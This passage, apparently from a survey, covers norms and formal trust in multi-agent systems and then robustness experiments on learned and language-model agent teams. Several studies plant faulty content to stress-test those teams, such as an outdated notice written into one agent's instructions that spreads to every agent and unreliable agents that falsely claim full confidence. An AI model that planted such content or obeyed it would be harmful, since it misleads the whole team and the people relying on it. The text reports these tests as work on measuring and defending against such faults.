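$Q$ is a set of normative states, and $q_0$ is the initial one. The function $\delta_n(s,q)$ lists the joint actions forbidden when the environment is in state $s$ and the norm is in state $q$, and $\delta_u$ updates $q$ as the environment changes. For the supplier, $q$ can record whose turn it is and advance to the next agent after each round, so that every request is eventually met. A queue, in which $q$ records the order of the requests, also ensures this. Normative states can also represent a team's rules being stricter during a cyber-attack than on an ordinary day.

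A designer could get the same effect by adding "whose turn it is" to the environment's state and applying a fixed norm to the larger state. The dynamic version adds a way to work out how much memory the norm needs. This is part of norm synthesis, the problem of deciding whether any norm achieves a given objective if all agents comply. Huang, Ruan and colleagues proved that this problem is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the size of the system. They also proved that an exponential number of normative states is always enough.

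The two complexity results alone do not show that memory makes synthesis harder, because the problems also differ in other ways. Shoham and Tennenholtz count the states of one agent and require only that it can travel between focal states. Huang, Ruan and colleagues count the states of the whole environment and allow any objective in a branching-time logic, which can express what happens in some or all possible futures. Even a few robots have a huge number of joint states, and the computation grows exponentially with that number, so the general method is practical only for small models.

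### How a newcomer recognises the norms

In norm recognition, an agent joins a running system and tries to identify the norm in force. It knows the norm is one of a list of candidates, but it sees only part of what happens and cannot observe norms directly. Huang, Ruan and colleagues ask whether the agent will eventually identify the norm however events unfold and, if not, whether at least one course of events would reveal it.

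In their example, a new customer knows that the supplier uses either a fixed rota or a queue, and sees only which customers are currently waiting. If everyone asks again immediately after being served, the queue produces the same order as the rota, so the newcomer cannot tell them apart. If it could cancel a request and make it again, it could find out which norm applies, because it would lose its place under the queue but be served at the usual point under the rota. However, the newcomer might never think of cancelling. Changing the rota so that it moves on by two places each time also solves the problem, because the two norms then produce different orders whatever the newcomer does.

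Checking whether every newcomer will learn the norm is easier than checking whether some course of events reveals it, even though the first guarantee is stronger. To check the first, an algorithm runs the system under the true norm alongside the system under another candidate, keeps only the pairs of runs that look identical to the newcomer, and searches for a pair that can continue for ever. This takes polynomial time. Checking the second is PSPACE-complete. The algorithm has to track the set of states the newcomer still considers possible, and the number of such sets grows exponentially. A positive answer does not guarantee that the newcomer can bring about the revealing events, because they may also depend on what the other agents do.

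### Norms that agents can break

In these models, a norm deletes the transitions that would violate it, so a violation cannot happen. A shield comes close to this in practice. Most norms between people can be broken. For example, a driver can pull out in front of another car, but usually doesn't because of the possible consequences or because it would be wrong. Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that all agents obey, and left open how vulnerable a society would be to agents that disobey. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that obeying a particular law may be irrational for some agents when different designers build them.

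Huang, Ruan and colleagues suggest replacing the list of forbidden actions with a cost to each agent for every action, but they did not develop this version. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, did build a model with norms that agents can break. A norm $\nu$ is a function that returns 1 if an agent's history violates it and 0 otherwise. Agent $i$ then maximises its ordinary reward $R_i$ minus the expected cost of its violations:

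$$R'_i=R_i-\sum_{N}P_i(N\mid h)\sum_{\nu\in N}C_i(\nu)\,\nu(h)$$

$P_i(N\mid h)$ is the probability that agent $i$ assigns to the set of norms $N$ after history $h$, and $C_i(\nu)$ is the agent's loss from violating norm $\nu$.

Suppose that a robot gains 5 points by cutting in front of a bed and loses 8 if doing so violates a norm. It will cut in whenever it estimates that the probability of the norm being in force is below $5/8$. A newcomer that has not yet seen enough beds given priority will therefore break the norm, even if it would willingly follow one it was sure of. The loss in this model represents the agent's own motivation to comply. A fine would enter the calculation in the same way, but only if someone detected the violation.

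If robots cannot violate a norm, a proof can show that no robot ever cuts in. If they can violate it, the most one can prove is that robots with certain beliefs and incentives gain nothing by cutting in.

### What trust consists of

If agents can break norms, relying on them involves a risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Principles of Trust for MAS. Cognitive Anatomy, Social Importance, and Quantification*, describe trust as both a mental state and a social relation, and call it a bet. In their theory, one agent trusts another for a particular goal. The trust consists of several beliefs, three of which Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik later turned into mathematics:

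- Competence: Alice believes that Bob is able to achieve the goal.
- Disposition: Alice believes that Bob is willing to do it.
- Dependence: Alice believes that she needs Bob to achieve it (strong dependence), or that she will do better by relying on him than by not relying on him (weak dependence).

Keeping these apart is useful because they call for different remedies. If the hospital's dispatcher has little trust in a robot, the remedy is a new battery when the robot's battery is weak, but a change to its reward when it puts its own deliveries first. A single probability that the sample will arrive would be equally low in both cases, so it wouldn't help the hospital choose the remedy.

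Logicians have formalised the theory in several ways. *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust*, by Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini, uses a logic of belief and action to express whether an agent has the opportunity, skill and will to do a task, and to define trust, distrust and lack of trust. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik reviewed earlier formal versions and found that none quantified trust or dealt with automatic checking. They designed the logic PRTL* (probabilistic rational temporal logic) to do both.

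### How PRTL* represents trust

PRTL* describes a stochastic game, which is the Markov game of the previous section without its rewards. Labels on the states record facts such as "Alice is richer than Bob".

Each agent also has a set of goals and a single intention. Goals are lasting attitudes, such as being cautious with money. An intention is a commitment to act in a certain way, and each intention corresponds to one strategy for choosing actions. The game can therefore change either when agents act or when an agent changes its intention while the world stays the same. An agent's legal intentions are those it could adopt, and its possible intentions are those it would actually consider given its goals and what has happened.

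Agents cannot see one another's goals or intentions, so agent $A$ has preference functions over agent $B$, which give the probabilities that $A$ assigns in advance to $B$'s goals and intentions. Despite their name, these functions do not describe what $A$ wants. When $A$ knows nothing about $B$, it can treat all of $B$'s possible goals and intentions as equally likely.

From these numbers and the rules of the game, $A$ can calculate the probability $\Pr_A(\rho)$ of any history $\rho$, including the hidden changes of mind. $A$'s belief in a history, once it has made the observations $o$, is

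$$\mathrm{be}_A(\rho)=\frac{\Pr_A(\rho)}{\sum_{\rho'}\Pr_A(\rho')}$$

where the sum runs over all histories that would have looked the same to $A$. This is Bayes' rule, and it assumes that agents remember everything they have observed.

Competence trust and disposition trust are averages over these beliefs. For an outcome $\psi$ that $A$ wants from $B$,

$$\mathrm{CT}_{A,B}(\psi)=\sum_\rho \mathrm{be}_A(\rho)\max_{x\ \text{legal}}\Pr(\psi\mid\rho,x)$$

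$$\mathrm{DT}_{A,B}(\psi)=\sum_\rho \mathrm{be}_A(\rho)\min_{x\ \text{possible}}\Pr(\psi\mid\rho,x)$$

where $x$ is an intention of $B$. Competence trust assumes that $B$ adopts the best intention open to it, and disposition trust assumes the worst of those it would consider. These are the simplified forms for a system in which an agent's mental state settles what it does next, and for claims that trust is at least some value. For claims that it is at most some value, the maximum and minimum change places.

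Strong dependence means, roughly, that $A$ does not expect $\psi$ with the required probability but would if $B$ took on the right intention. Weak dependence compares what $A$ expects from $B$ with the best that $A$ could achieve by changing its own intention. Formulas can also contain other formulas, for instance to state that Bob is at least 70% sure that Alice's trust in him is at least one half.

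### Alice, Bob and ten dollars

Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik illustrate the logic with a game from the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers. Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he turns the 15 dollars into 40 and then either shares the result equally or keeps it all.

| Payoffs (Alice, Bob) | Bob shares | Bob keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Alice invests | 20, 20 | 0, 40 |
| Alice withholds | 10, 5 | 10, 5 |

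If Bob cares only about money, he keeps the 40 dollars. If Alice foresees this, she withholds her money, and both end up with less than they could have had. Kuipers addresses this by counting trust as part of the payoff. If Bob gains the equivalent of 5 dollars by earning Alice's trust and loses 20 by betraying it, sharing is worth 25 dollars to him, compared with 20 for keeping everything. PRTL* instead models the reasoning behind such choices.

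In the model, Alice is either active and invests with probability 0.9, or passive and invests with probability 0.3. Bob is either an opportunist, who always keeps the money, or an investor, who looks for long-term profit. An investor shares the money if he is more than 70% sure that Alice is active, and otherwise keeps it.

Bob starts with a belief of $2/3$ that Alice is active, which is too low for him to share. Once she has invested, his belief is

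$$\frac{\frac23\times0.9}{\frac23\times0.9+\frac13\times0.3}=\frac67\approx0.86$$

so an investor now shares. Alice's investment changes Bob's behaviour by giving him evidence about her.

Alice knows none of this reasoning. She gives equal probabilities to Bob being an investor and an opportunist, and thinks that an investor shares with probability $3/4$ and an opportunist never does. After she has invested, her three attitudes towards Bob sharing are:

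- Competence trust: $\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times1=1$, because either kind of Bob could share.
- Disposition trust: $\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times0=\tfrac12$, because an investor now will share and an opportunist won't.
- Belief: $\tfrac12\times\tfrac34+\tfrac12\times0=\tfrac38$.

Alice's disposition trust differs from her belief because it uses Bob's actual rule for forming intentions, which she cannot observe, while her belief uses her own estimate. The difference can affect her decision. With a belief of $3/8$, she would expect investing to return 7.50 dollars on average, less than the 10 she already has. With a disposition trust of $1/2$, she would expect to break even. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik acknowledge that it may be unrealistic for Alice's trust to depend on something hidden from her. They describe an alternative definition that uses her preference function and would make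 her disposition trust $3/8$ as well. They kept the simpler definition because the alternative would need preferences about preferences when one agent reasons about another's trust.

The two players also assign different probabilities to both of them finishing with 20 dollars. An active Alice puts it at about 0.34. Bob, if he is an investor, puts it at 0.7, mainly because he knows his own goal.

If Alice and Bob play again for the same stakes and Bob's goal is unchanged, we can apply Bayes' rule to the same numbers. Alice's disposition trust equals the probability she assigns to Bob being an investor, so the table also shows what would happen if she had started with a different opinion of him.

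| Alice's initial probability that Bob is an investor | Disposition trust in round 1 | Belief that he will share in round 1 | Disposition trust in round 2 if he kept the money | Disposition trust in round 2 if he shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.69 | 1 |

If Alice starts out confident, she trusts Bob more after he has taken her money (0.69) than a neutral Alice does before he has acted (0.50). Her initial level of trust therefore matters a lot when there are few observations, but it matters less over time because each time Bob keeps the money, the odds that he is an investor fall to a quarter of their previous value.

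Bob could exploit Alice's trust by sharing once. Her preference function assigns opportunists zero probability of sharing, so a single act of sharing makes her completely certain that he is an investor. Nothing he does afterwards can change her mind, because she thinks investors sometimes keep the money too. Giving opportunists a 10% chance of sharing would prevent this. If Alice started out neutral, her disposition trust would then be 0.88 after Bob shared, and later losses would lower it.

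### Which questions a computer can answer

Whether a PRTL* formula holds is undecidable in general, even for a single agent whose beliefs don't influence its goals or intentions. The proof uses a machine that reads letters and moves at random between hidden states. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether some sequence of letters makes it accept with at least a given probability. This is equivalent to asking whether an agent that sees the letters but not the states can ever believe, with at least that probability, that the machine is in an accepting state.

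Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik identify three restricted versions of the problem that a computer can solve.

| What the formula can express | Main restrictions | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and trust over a fixed number of steps | No "always" or "until", and a fixed depth of beliefs about beliefs | Between PSPACE-hard and EXPTIME |
| Long-run properties of one agent's beliefs and trust | No beliefs about beliefs, no influence of beliefs on intentions, and stable beliefs | PSPACE-complete |
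| Whether an agent will, with a given probability, become certain of a fact | The fact stays true once it is true | Polynomial time |

"Stable" means that the truth of a belief or trust formula may depend on which states the agent still considers possible, but not on how probable it considers them. This severely restricts a theory of trust. If Bob keeps taking the money, a neutral Alice's disposition trust falls from 0.20 after one round to 0.06 after two, although she still considers both kinds of Bob possible. A formula with a threshold of 0.1 is then true after one round and false after two, so the long-run version excludes it, along with much other gradual learning. The version with a fixed number of steps can handle this case for as many rounds as the designer specifies. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik consider this version the most suitable for a working tool, which they left for later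 work.

### Neural networks without stated goals

Alice's calculation depends on a list of Bob's possible goals, with a probability for each. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik suggest taking the probabilities from past experience, personal preferences or social norms, and starting with equal probabilities if no such information is available. For people, they also mention sensors that estimate trust from brain activity and skin response. These suggestions help set the probabilities, but they require an existing list of goals, which nobody has written for a robot whose policy is a neural network.

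One way round this is to treat goals only as names for patterns of behaviour. Since every intention in PRTL* corresponds to a strategy, an engineer could list a few policies a robot might follow, such as "gives way to beds" and "gives way only when blocked", and let the dispatcher learn which best fits the robot's behaviour. The numbers would then be meaningful even if the network contains nothing resembling a goal. But they could mislead if the list omits the robot's actual policy, because Bayes' rule only updates the probabilities of policies on the list.

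The distinction between competence and disposition is harder to preserve for a network with fixed weights, which has only one policy. If the legal and possible intentions both consist of that policy alone, the maximum and minimum in the definitions are equal, and the two kinds of trust have the same value. For a language model, "legal intentions" could perhaps mean everything that permitted prompts can make it do, and "possible intentions" what it does under its current prompt. That would restore the difference between what the model can do and what it will do, but the definition gives no method for searching all permitted prompts for the best behaviour. Experiments are needed to determine whether people and language models revise their trust in anything like this way.

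Assuming a list of norms raises a similar problem. Huang, Ruan and colleagues argue that this loses no generality, because only finitely many norms differ in their effect on a given system. This is correct, but the number can be exponential, and a newcomer needs a list short enough to use. Another option is to infer norms from behaviour. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* takes this approach from the designer's side and finds that deriving a norm from observed behaviour is NP-complete, as is making the smallest adequate change to an existing norm.

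Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan model how newcomers infer a group's norms. Their agents assume that everyone else follows a shared set of norms, and treat an action against an agent's own interest as evidence of a norm. For example, if several agents walk around an apple tree on someone else's land, an observing agent assigns a higher probability to a norm against taking those apples. In a simulated world with apples, land and a river that needs cleaning, agents learned norms with orders of magnitude less experience than methods that learn habits from punishment. The norms also persisted when new agents replaced experienced ones. In other simulations, norms arise without anyone designing them.

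This is the best of the replies because a newcomer no longer needs a short list of complete norms, though it still needs the vocabulary to build them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave their agents concepts such as "apple" and "foreign territory", and let them see everything that happened. A hospital robot would have to recognise a bed in a camera image before it could consider a norm about beds, so the gap left by the glass door in its training would also affect its knowledge of the norms. Learners also assume that the others know the norms for certain, so if the older robots are still guessing, a newcomer may take their mistakes for norms.

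Engineers can at least check the resulting numbers without settling whether a network has goals. If the dispatcher gives a robot a 0.75 probability of delivering urgent samples on time, about three in four should arrive on time. If only half do, the preference function is wrong, and so is any conclusion about trust proved from it.

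## Experiments on robustness to faults and noise

A robot that delivers three out of four urgent samples on an ordinary day may do much worse when its messages stop arriving. Engineers can use fault injection to study this before it happens on the wards. They cause the fault on purpose, in a simulator or a test copy of the system, and compare the result with an undisturbed run. If everything else stays the same, a difference between the two runs shows what the fault did. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces fault injection from early tools that imitated faults in processors and memory to "chaos engineering", in which engineers inject faults into live services.

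### Two expected returns

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define robustness and resilience by the team's return, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less. Let $u$ be a disturbance drawn from a set $\mathcal U$, and let $r_t$ be the team's reward at step $t$. Robustness is the expected return while the disturbance acts:

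$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{u\sim\mathcal U}\,\mathbb E_{s_0\sim\rho_0}\,\mathbb E_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $s_0$ is an ordinary starting state, drawn from the distribution $\rho_0$. Resilience is the expected return after the disturbance has ended:

$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{u\sim\mathcal U}\,\mathbb E_{s_u\sim\rho_u}\,\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=t_u}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

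The team now starts at step $t_u$ from $s_u$, the state the disturbance left it in. The last expectation no longer contains $u$, because nothing disturbs the team from then on.

Suppose that two hospital teams each spend an hour with noisy cameras:

| Deliveries per hour | Normal | With noisy cameras | After the noise stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| Team B | 12 | 4 | 12 |

Team A is robust but not resilient, because it copes with the noise but ends the hour with its robots jammed around the lift in an arrangement they never encountered in training. Team B is the reverse. Li and colleagues found trained teams of both kinds, and attribute teams like A mainly to a lack of such unusual states in training.

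Other researchers use the words differently. In *ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each language-model agent gives a random answer with probability $p$ in each round of a discussion. If $F(p)$ is the team's accuracy, its "resilience" is

$$R=\frac{1}{F(0)}\int_0^1 F(p)\,dp$$

Because the disturbance never ends here, this measures robustness in Li and colleagues' terms. It is also a ratio, the form used in some agent benchmarks, so a bad team can score well. A team whose accuracy falls steadily from 90% to 30% scores 0.67, while a team that is right 30% of the time whatever happens scores a perfect 1. Li and colleagues' absolute return instead favours teams that did well to begin with. Reporting the normal and disturbed scores side by side avoids both problems.

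### Average, worst case and certified bound

Both of Li and colleagues' formulas average over disturbances, which can obscure a rare disaster. If 99 out of 100 equally likely disturbances leave the team's return unchanged and the last one stops every delivery, average robustness is 99% of the normal return, but the worst case, $\min_{u\in\mathcal U}J(\pi,u)$, is zero. In *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark with more than 60 tasks, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) also mention risk-sensitive measures, one of which averages only the worst few per cent of outcomes.

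Experimenters can rarely calculate the true minimum, so they search for it, for instance by training an attacker to do as much damage as possible. The worst result they find may still be too optimistic, because a better search might find a worse one. Li and colleagues tested changes in the environment, such as altered masses or speeds, by taking the worst of 50 random samples. If 1% of the possible settings were disastrous, 50 samples would miss all of them with probability $0.99^{50}\approx0.61$.

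A certified bound is a value that the return provably cannot fall below under any disturbance in $\mathcal U$. The true worst case lies between this bound and the worst result found, and the gap can be wide for large networks. Disturbances outside $\mathcal U$ could still push the return below the certified bound.

The timing of a disturbance also matters. Gu and colleagues added noise to the observations or actions of a simulated running robot, and its performance fell faster when the noise appeared only after training. They also tested two multiagent algorithms on a version of the robot in which two agents each control some of the joints. Both algorithms performed worse when noise affected the agents' observations, actions or rewards, even though the noise was present during training.

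### Thirteen disturbances of learned teams

Li and colleagues report the largest experiment on learned teams, with 82,620 runs. They trained one team for each combination of 5 random seeds, 34 training configurations and 18 tasks, or 3,060 teams in total. They tested each team under 27 conditions, which were normal operation, 13 disturbances, and the period after each disturbance. All the tasks ran in simulators, though the simulators used models of real robots or data from real networks. Six tasks involved a pair of robot hands, six a swarm of small drones, three traffic control and three voltage control in a power grid.

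| Part disturbed | Kinds of disturbance | Agents affected | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random noise, the most misleading change at each step, a trained attacker | All slightly, or one strongly | 6 |
| Actions | Random actions, the worst action at each step, a trained saboteur | All slightly, or one strongly | 6 |
| Environment | The worst of 50 sampled settings | – | 1 |

Developers usually tune a team for its return under normal conditions, which Li and colleagues call cooperation. The researchers asked whether this tuning also makes the team robust. Under mild disturbance, teams that cooperated well were also robust and resilient. The more a disturbance reduced the return, the weaker this link became. This trend had a correlation of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. Under severe disturbance, robustness and resilience were also only weakly related to each other.

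Some of this follows from the definitions. Without any disturbance, robustness equals the normal return, and a very slight disturbance can hardly change which team comes first. But experiments are needed to measure how much the connection between normal return and robustness weakens under disturbances of the size researchers actually test. A high score in an undisturbed simulator is decent evidence that a team will cope with a slightly noisy camera, but poor evidence that it will cope with a sabotaged robot.

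Robustness to one kind of disturbance was also a poor predictor of robustness to another. Teams' scores under different observation disturbances tended to rise and fall together, as did their scores under different action disturbances, but the correlation between observation and action scores was significantly lower. Li and colleagues call the two groups "uncorrelated", but their test shows only that the correlations differ. They do point to an earlier method that trained teams to withstand bad actions but left them vulnerable to false observations.

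They found a similar gap between disturbing every agent and disturbing one. This result is harder to interpret because the single agent's disturbance was also twice as large, so the gap could come from the number of agents affected, the size of the disturbance, or both. Either way, a hospital that has tested its robots with slightly noisy cameras should still test what happens when one camera fails badly.

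The three training algorithms, MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, were about equally robust overall but had different weaknesses. Teams trained with MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, while those trained with the other two coped better with disturbed observations. Li and colleagues suggest that MADDPG has the advantage with disturbed actions because it keeps adding noise to the agents' actions throughout training, whereas the policies of the other two become more predictable as they converge. This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate that cause.

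Ordinary training settings had a stronger effect than the choice of algorithm in 9 of the 18 tasks. The best settings for each task raised robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% on average. One helpful setting was to stop training early and keep the version of the team with the highest combined score for cooperation, robustness and resilience. However, that score was measured under the same kinds of disturbance as the final test, so the gains may not extend to other kinds.

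Another setting controls whether all agents share one neural network. Sharing speeds up training, but it lowered all three scores on average. It helped when the agents had identical jobs, as the hospital's robots do. However, agents that share a network could also share a weakness, the kind Lardner wanted to avoid by using separate computers.

### Lost and damaged messages

In a language-model team, a message can arrive on time and in a valid format but lack a fact the next agent needs. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues studied such faults in more than 29,000 runs with 100 tasks, three models and three ways of organising the team. The tasks included shopping on a test website, managing an online shop, repairing software and doing office work. The researchers ran the same tasks with and without faults to separate failures caused by the faults from those that would have happened anyway.

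The three topologies differed in how a worker's findings reached the agent that made the final decision:

- Sequential: a planner instructs the worker, whose findings go to a verifier and then to the decision-maker.
- Hierarchical: a supervisor instructs the worker and receives the findings directly.
- Flat: the sequential path stays in place, and a second path takes the worker's findings straight to the decision-maker.

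Under faults, flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of runs, sequential teams in 3.3% and hierarchical teams in 3.2%. Flat teams have a second path for the worker's findings, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. When the findings were lost on the way to the verifier, a flat team could still use the other copy, and flat teams' success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than sequential teams'. When an earlier fault kept the worker from receiving its instructions, neither path carried anything useful, and the difference was at most 0.5 points.

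The 53.0% figure therefore depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the worker's findings, where the second path helps, and only one affected its instructions. The researchers also designed the injected fault so that it didn't affect the second path. With a different mix of faults, the flat topology might have had almost no advantage.

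In a smaller experiment, the researchers let the same corruption reach more of the messages. They also tested a protected version of each team, which sent lost messages again, checked the evidence, and fetched it again if anything was missing or inconsistent. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 18.

| Where the corruption reached | Sequential | Sequential, protected | Flat | Flat, protected |
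|---|---|---|---|---|
| First delivery of the findings | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| First delivery and later replacements | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Every path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A second path for information helps only if the fault does not affect it too. Checking the source again can correct a corrupted finding, but resending the finding cannot. If a hospital robot reports an improbable position, the dispatcher should check a sensor in the corridor instead of asking the robot for its position again.

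In the shop-management tasks, some teams recovered from a missing website reply without any special protection, because the worker checked the website repeatedly. For one model, Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs of sequential and hierarchical teams in which one of the website's replies went missing. In 82 runs, a later reply supplied a table of data, and 74 of these runs succeeded. The 28 runs without a later table all failed. When the worker's final findings went missing instead, the worker had already stopped checking the website, and none of the 110 corresponding runs succeeded.

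### Failures that nobody notices

A lost message often causes a visible problem because another agent is waiting for it, but a message with a missing part may not. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the team neither rejects the message nor stops, and the task later fails. Of 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, but the rate varied greatly between types of fault.

| Fault | Share of its failures that were silent |
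|---|---|
| Findings only partly delivered | 76.2% |
| Content corrupted | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered again | 10.0% |
| Instructions lost | 2.3% |
| Findings lost or too late | 0% |

In one case, a message reached the verifier without three required pieces of evidence, and the verifier accepted it. The agents' final answer was correct, but Zhou and colleagues counted the run as a failure because some of their tasks also require the evidence to be in order. This strict standard counts more failures from partial messages than a user who reads only the answer would. It seems right for a hospital that must be able to justify releasing a drug, but too strict for a question about which lift is free.

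The second path barely reduced silent failures. In the runs with complete records, it cut the overall failure rate from 94.6% in sequential teams to 32.1%, but silent failures fell only from 17.6% of runs to 16.6%. They therefore made up about half of the remaining failures. A hospital that adds a second path and sees far fewer error messages could easily overestimate how much safer it has become.

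Which fault does the most harm also depends on the task. In flat teams, corrupted content caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail, but only 3.1% of software repairs. Partly delivered findings caused 53.0% of shopping runs and every software repair to fail. Replacing the language model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs, while changing the topology to add the second path rescued 19.3% to 27.0%.

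### One faulty member

In those experiments, faults arose while messages were in transit, but an agent can also send faulty work. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems. They either rewrote the agent's role description so that it would make subtle mistakes, or altered its messages directly, by default in a fifth of the lines. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging text quality.

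In Huang and colleagues' tests, performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in linear ones, where each agent passes its work to the next. Zhou and colleagues' hierarchical teams did as badly as their sequential ones, but they were arranged differently. Their supervisor had one worker and one path to it, whereas the top agent in Huang and colleagues' hierarchical systems usually saw several answers to the same question and could compare them. Both results suggest that a team needs a second source of the same information, and that an organisation chart alone is not enough to tell whether it has one.

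The comparison used only two systems for each structure, and the systems also differed in their roles and number of agents, so some of the difference between structures may come from the systems themselves. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are also old now.

Performance fell most in programming, by 22.6%, compared with 4.7% in translation. A slightly worse word rarely ruins a translation the way one wrong line can stop a program from working. Semantic errors harmed programs more than syntax errors, which are easier to spot. In a few cases the injected errors improved the result, by up to 12.1% for a system in which two agents debate and a third judges. Perhaps an obvious error prompted the debaters to look more closely.

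Huang and colleagues also tried two remedies, instructing every agent to challenge the messages it received and adding an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. In the two most vulnerable systems, the combination recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. However, an inspector built on the same model as the other agents could miss the same errors they do.

### Where an error enters the team

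An error does more damage when many agents read the output of the agent that makes it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in one agent's instructions and counted how many other agents came to rely on it. In five of six widely used frameworks, every agent eventually relied on it, including in teams with a designated reviewer.

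Two of the frameworks arrange agents in a star, with a manager at the center and workers around it. In both, an error that began with the manager reached all the agents. An error that began with a worker reached 15.9% of the agents in one framework and 9.7% in the other, because it could spread further only if the manager accepted it. The manager can therefore stop workers' errors from spreading, but it is a single point of failure. In the hospital, a wrong belief held by the dispatcher would be far more dangerous than the same belief held by one robot.

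The researchers describe the spread with a model similar to those for infectious diseases. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ relies on the error in round $t$. Then

$$s_i(t+1)=(1-\delta)\,s_i(t)+(1-s_i(t))\Big[1-\prod_{j}\big(1-\beta a_{ij}s_j(t)\big)\Big]$$

where $a_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $i$ reads agent $j$ and 0 otherwise, $\beta$ is the chance that one mistaken colleague convinces an agent in one round, and $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops the error. The product is the probability that none of the colleagues convinces agent $i$. For teams in which all the agents read one another, the best fit was $\beta=0.37$ and $\delta=0.025$. One mistaken colleague then convinces an agent with probability 0.37, but five do so with probability $1-0.63^5\approx0.90$.

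While few agents hold the error, it grows if

$$\beta\,\rho(A)>\delta$$

where $\rho(A)$, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of the $a_{ij}$, measures how strongly the network feeds messages back into itself. If six agents all read one another, $\rho(A)=5$, and $0.37\times5=1.85$ is far above 0.025. The condition can be misleading for one-way chains. There $\rho(A)=0$, so it predicts no lasting growth, yet one error can still travel down the whole line and spoil the final result.

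The model's curves follow the data closely, but Xie and colleagues chose $\beta$ and $\delta$ to fit those same data, so the match does not show that the model can predict how a new team will behave. They also placed the error in an agent's instructions, which language models learn to follow, so an ordinary mistake during a conversation might spread less.

*ResMAS* found that teams with more agents and more links between them withstood faults better, whereas in the experiments of Xie and colleagues, links spread the error to every agent. The type of error probably explains the difference. The faulty agents in *ResMAS* gave random answers, which were unlikely to agree with one another, so additional agents mostly supplied corrections. The outdated notice in Xie and colleagues' experiments was a single plausible claim that every agent could repeat. More links should therefore help when mistakes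 are independent and do harm when a mistake is convincing.

### Byzantine faults and the one-third limit

So far, the faulty agents have made particular kinds of mistake. Computer scientists call a member Byzantine if it may behave in any way at all, which includes telling different colleagues different things. The term goes back to a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. If members cannot sign their messages, a group of $n$ can guarantee agreement among its sound members only if the number of faulty ones, $f$, satisfies

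$$f<\frac{n}{3}$$

A group of three cannot tolerate one faulty member. Suppose the dispatcher tells robot B to use the north lift, but robot C tells B that the dispatcher said the south lift. B cannot tell whether the dispatcher gave two different orders or C is passing on the wrong one. A group of seven can tolerate two faulty members.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that teams of seven language models worked well when six members were Byzantine. In their method, agents adopt the answers of more confident neighbours, and the team then selects the answer with the highest average confidence. Agents either state their confidence or have it read from their networks' internal activity. When confidence was read from internal activity, all seven agents in fully connected teams ended up with the right answer to each of ten mathematics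 questions and ten safety questions.

This does not refute the theorem, which rules out a method that works against every possible behaviour of the faulty members. Only one behaviour was tested here, and it was mild, because the "Byzantine" agents were weaker models that tried to answer the questions. In preliminary tests with six of them, between 63% and 71% of the agents' first answers in mathematics were correct. The researchers had also picked the questions to separate strong models from weak ones. Moreover, the theorem concerns agreement among sound members, and a team with six faulty members out of seven has only one sound member, so there is no other sound member for it to agree with.

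In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested the version in which agents state their confidence. Each team had four strong agents, two weak ones and one that sent unreliable answers while always claiming full confidence. On 30 commonsense questions, the average accuracy of a fully connected team fell from 69.0% before discussion to 14.3% after it. An honest but badly overconfident model could cause similar damage.

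Lee and colleagues instead have each agent judge the answers it receives. The agent scores every neighbour's answer, discards up to $F$ of those that score lower than its own, and uses the rest to revise its answer. In the same test, average accuracy was 69.5% both before and after the discussion. The problem also occurs with better models. Four copies of GPT-5.6-sol solved every problem in a mathematics competition on their own. After a discussion with three unreliable agents, their accuracy was 10% with Zheng and colleagues' method and 93% with Lee and colleagues' method.

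The new method also has a guarantee that depends on the network's topology. Each agent must have at most $F$ Byzantine neighbours, and the network must be $(F+1)$-robust, meaning that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with $F+1$ or more neighbours outside that group. Under these conditions, every agent keeps at least one neighbour's answer after discarding the worst, and information can still spread from some agent to all the others. Any answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent.

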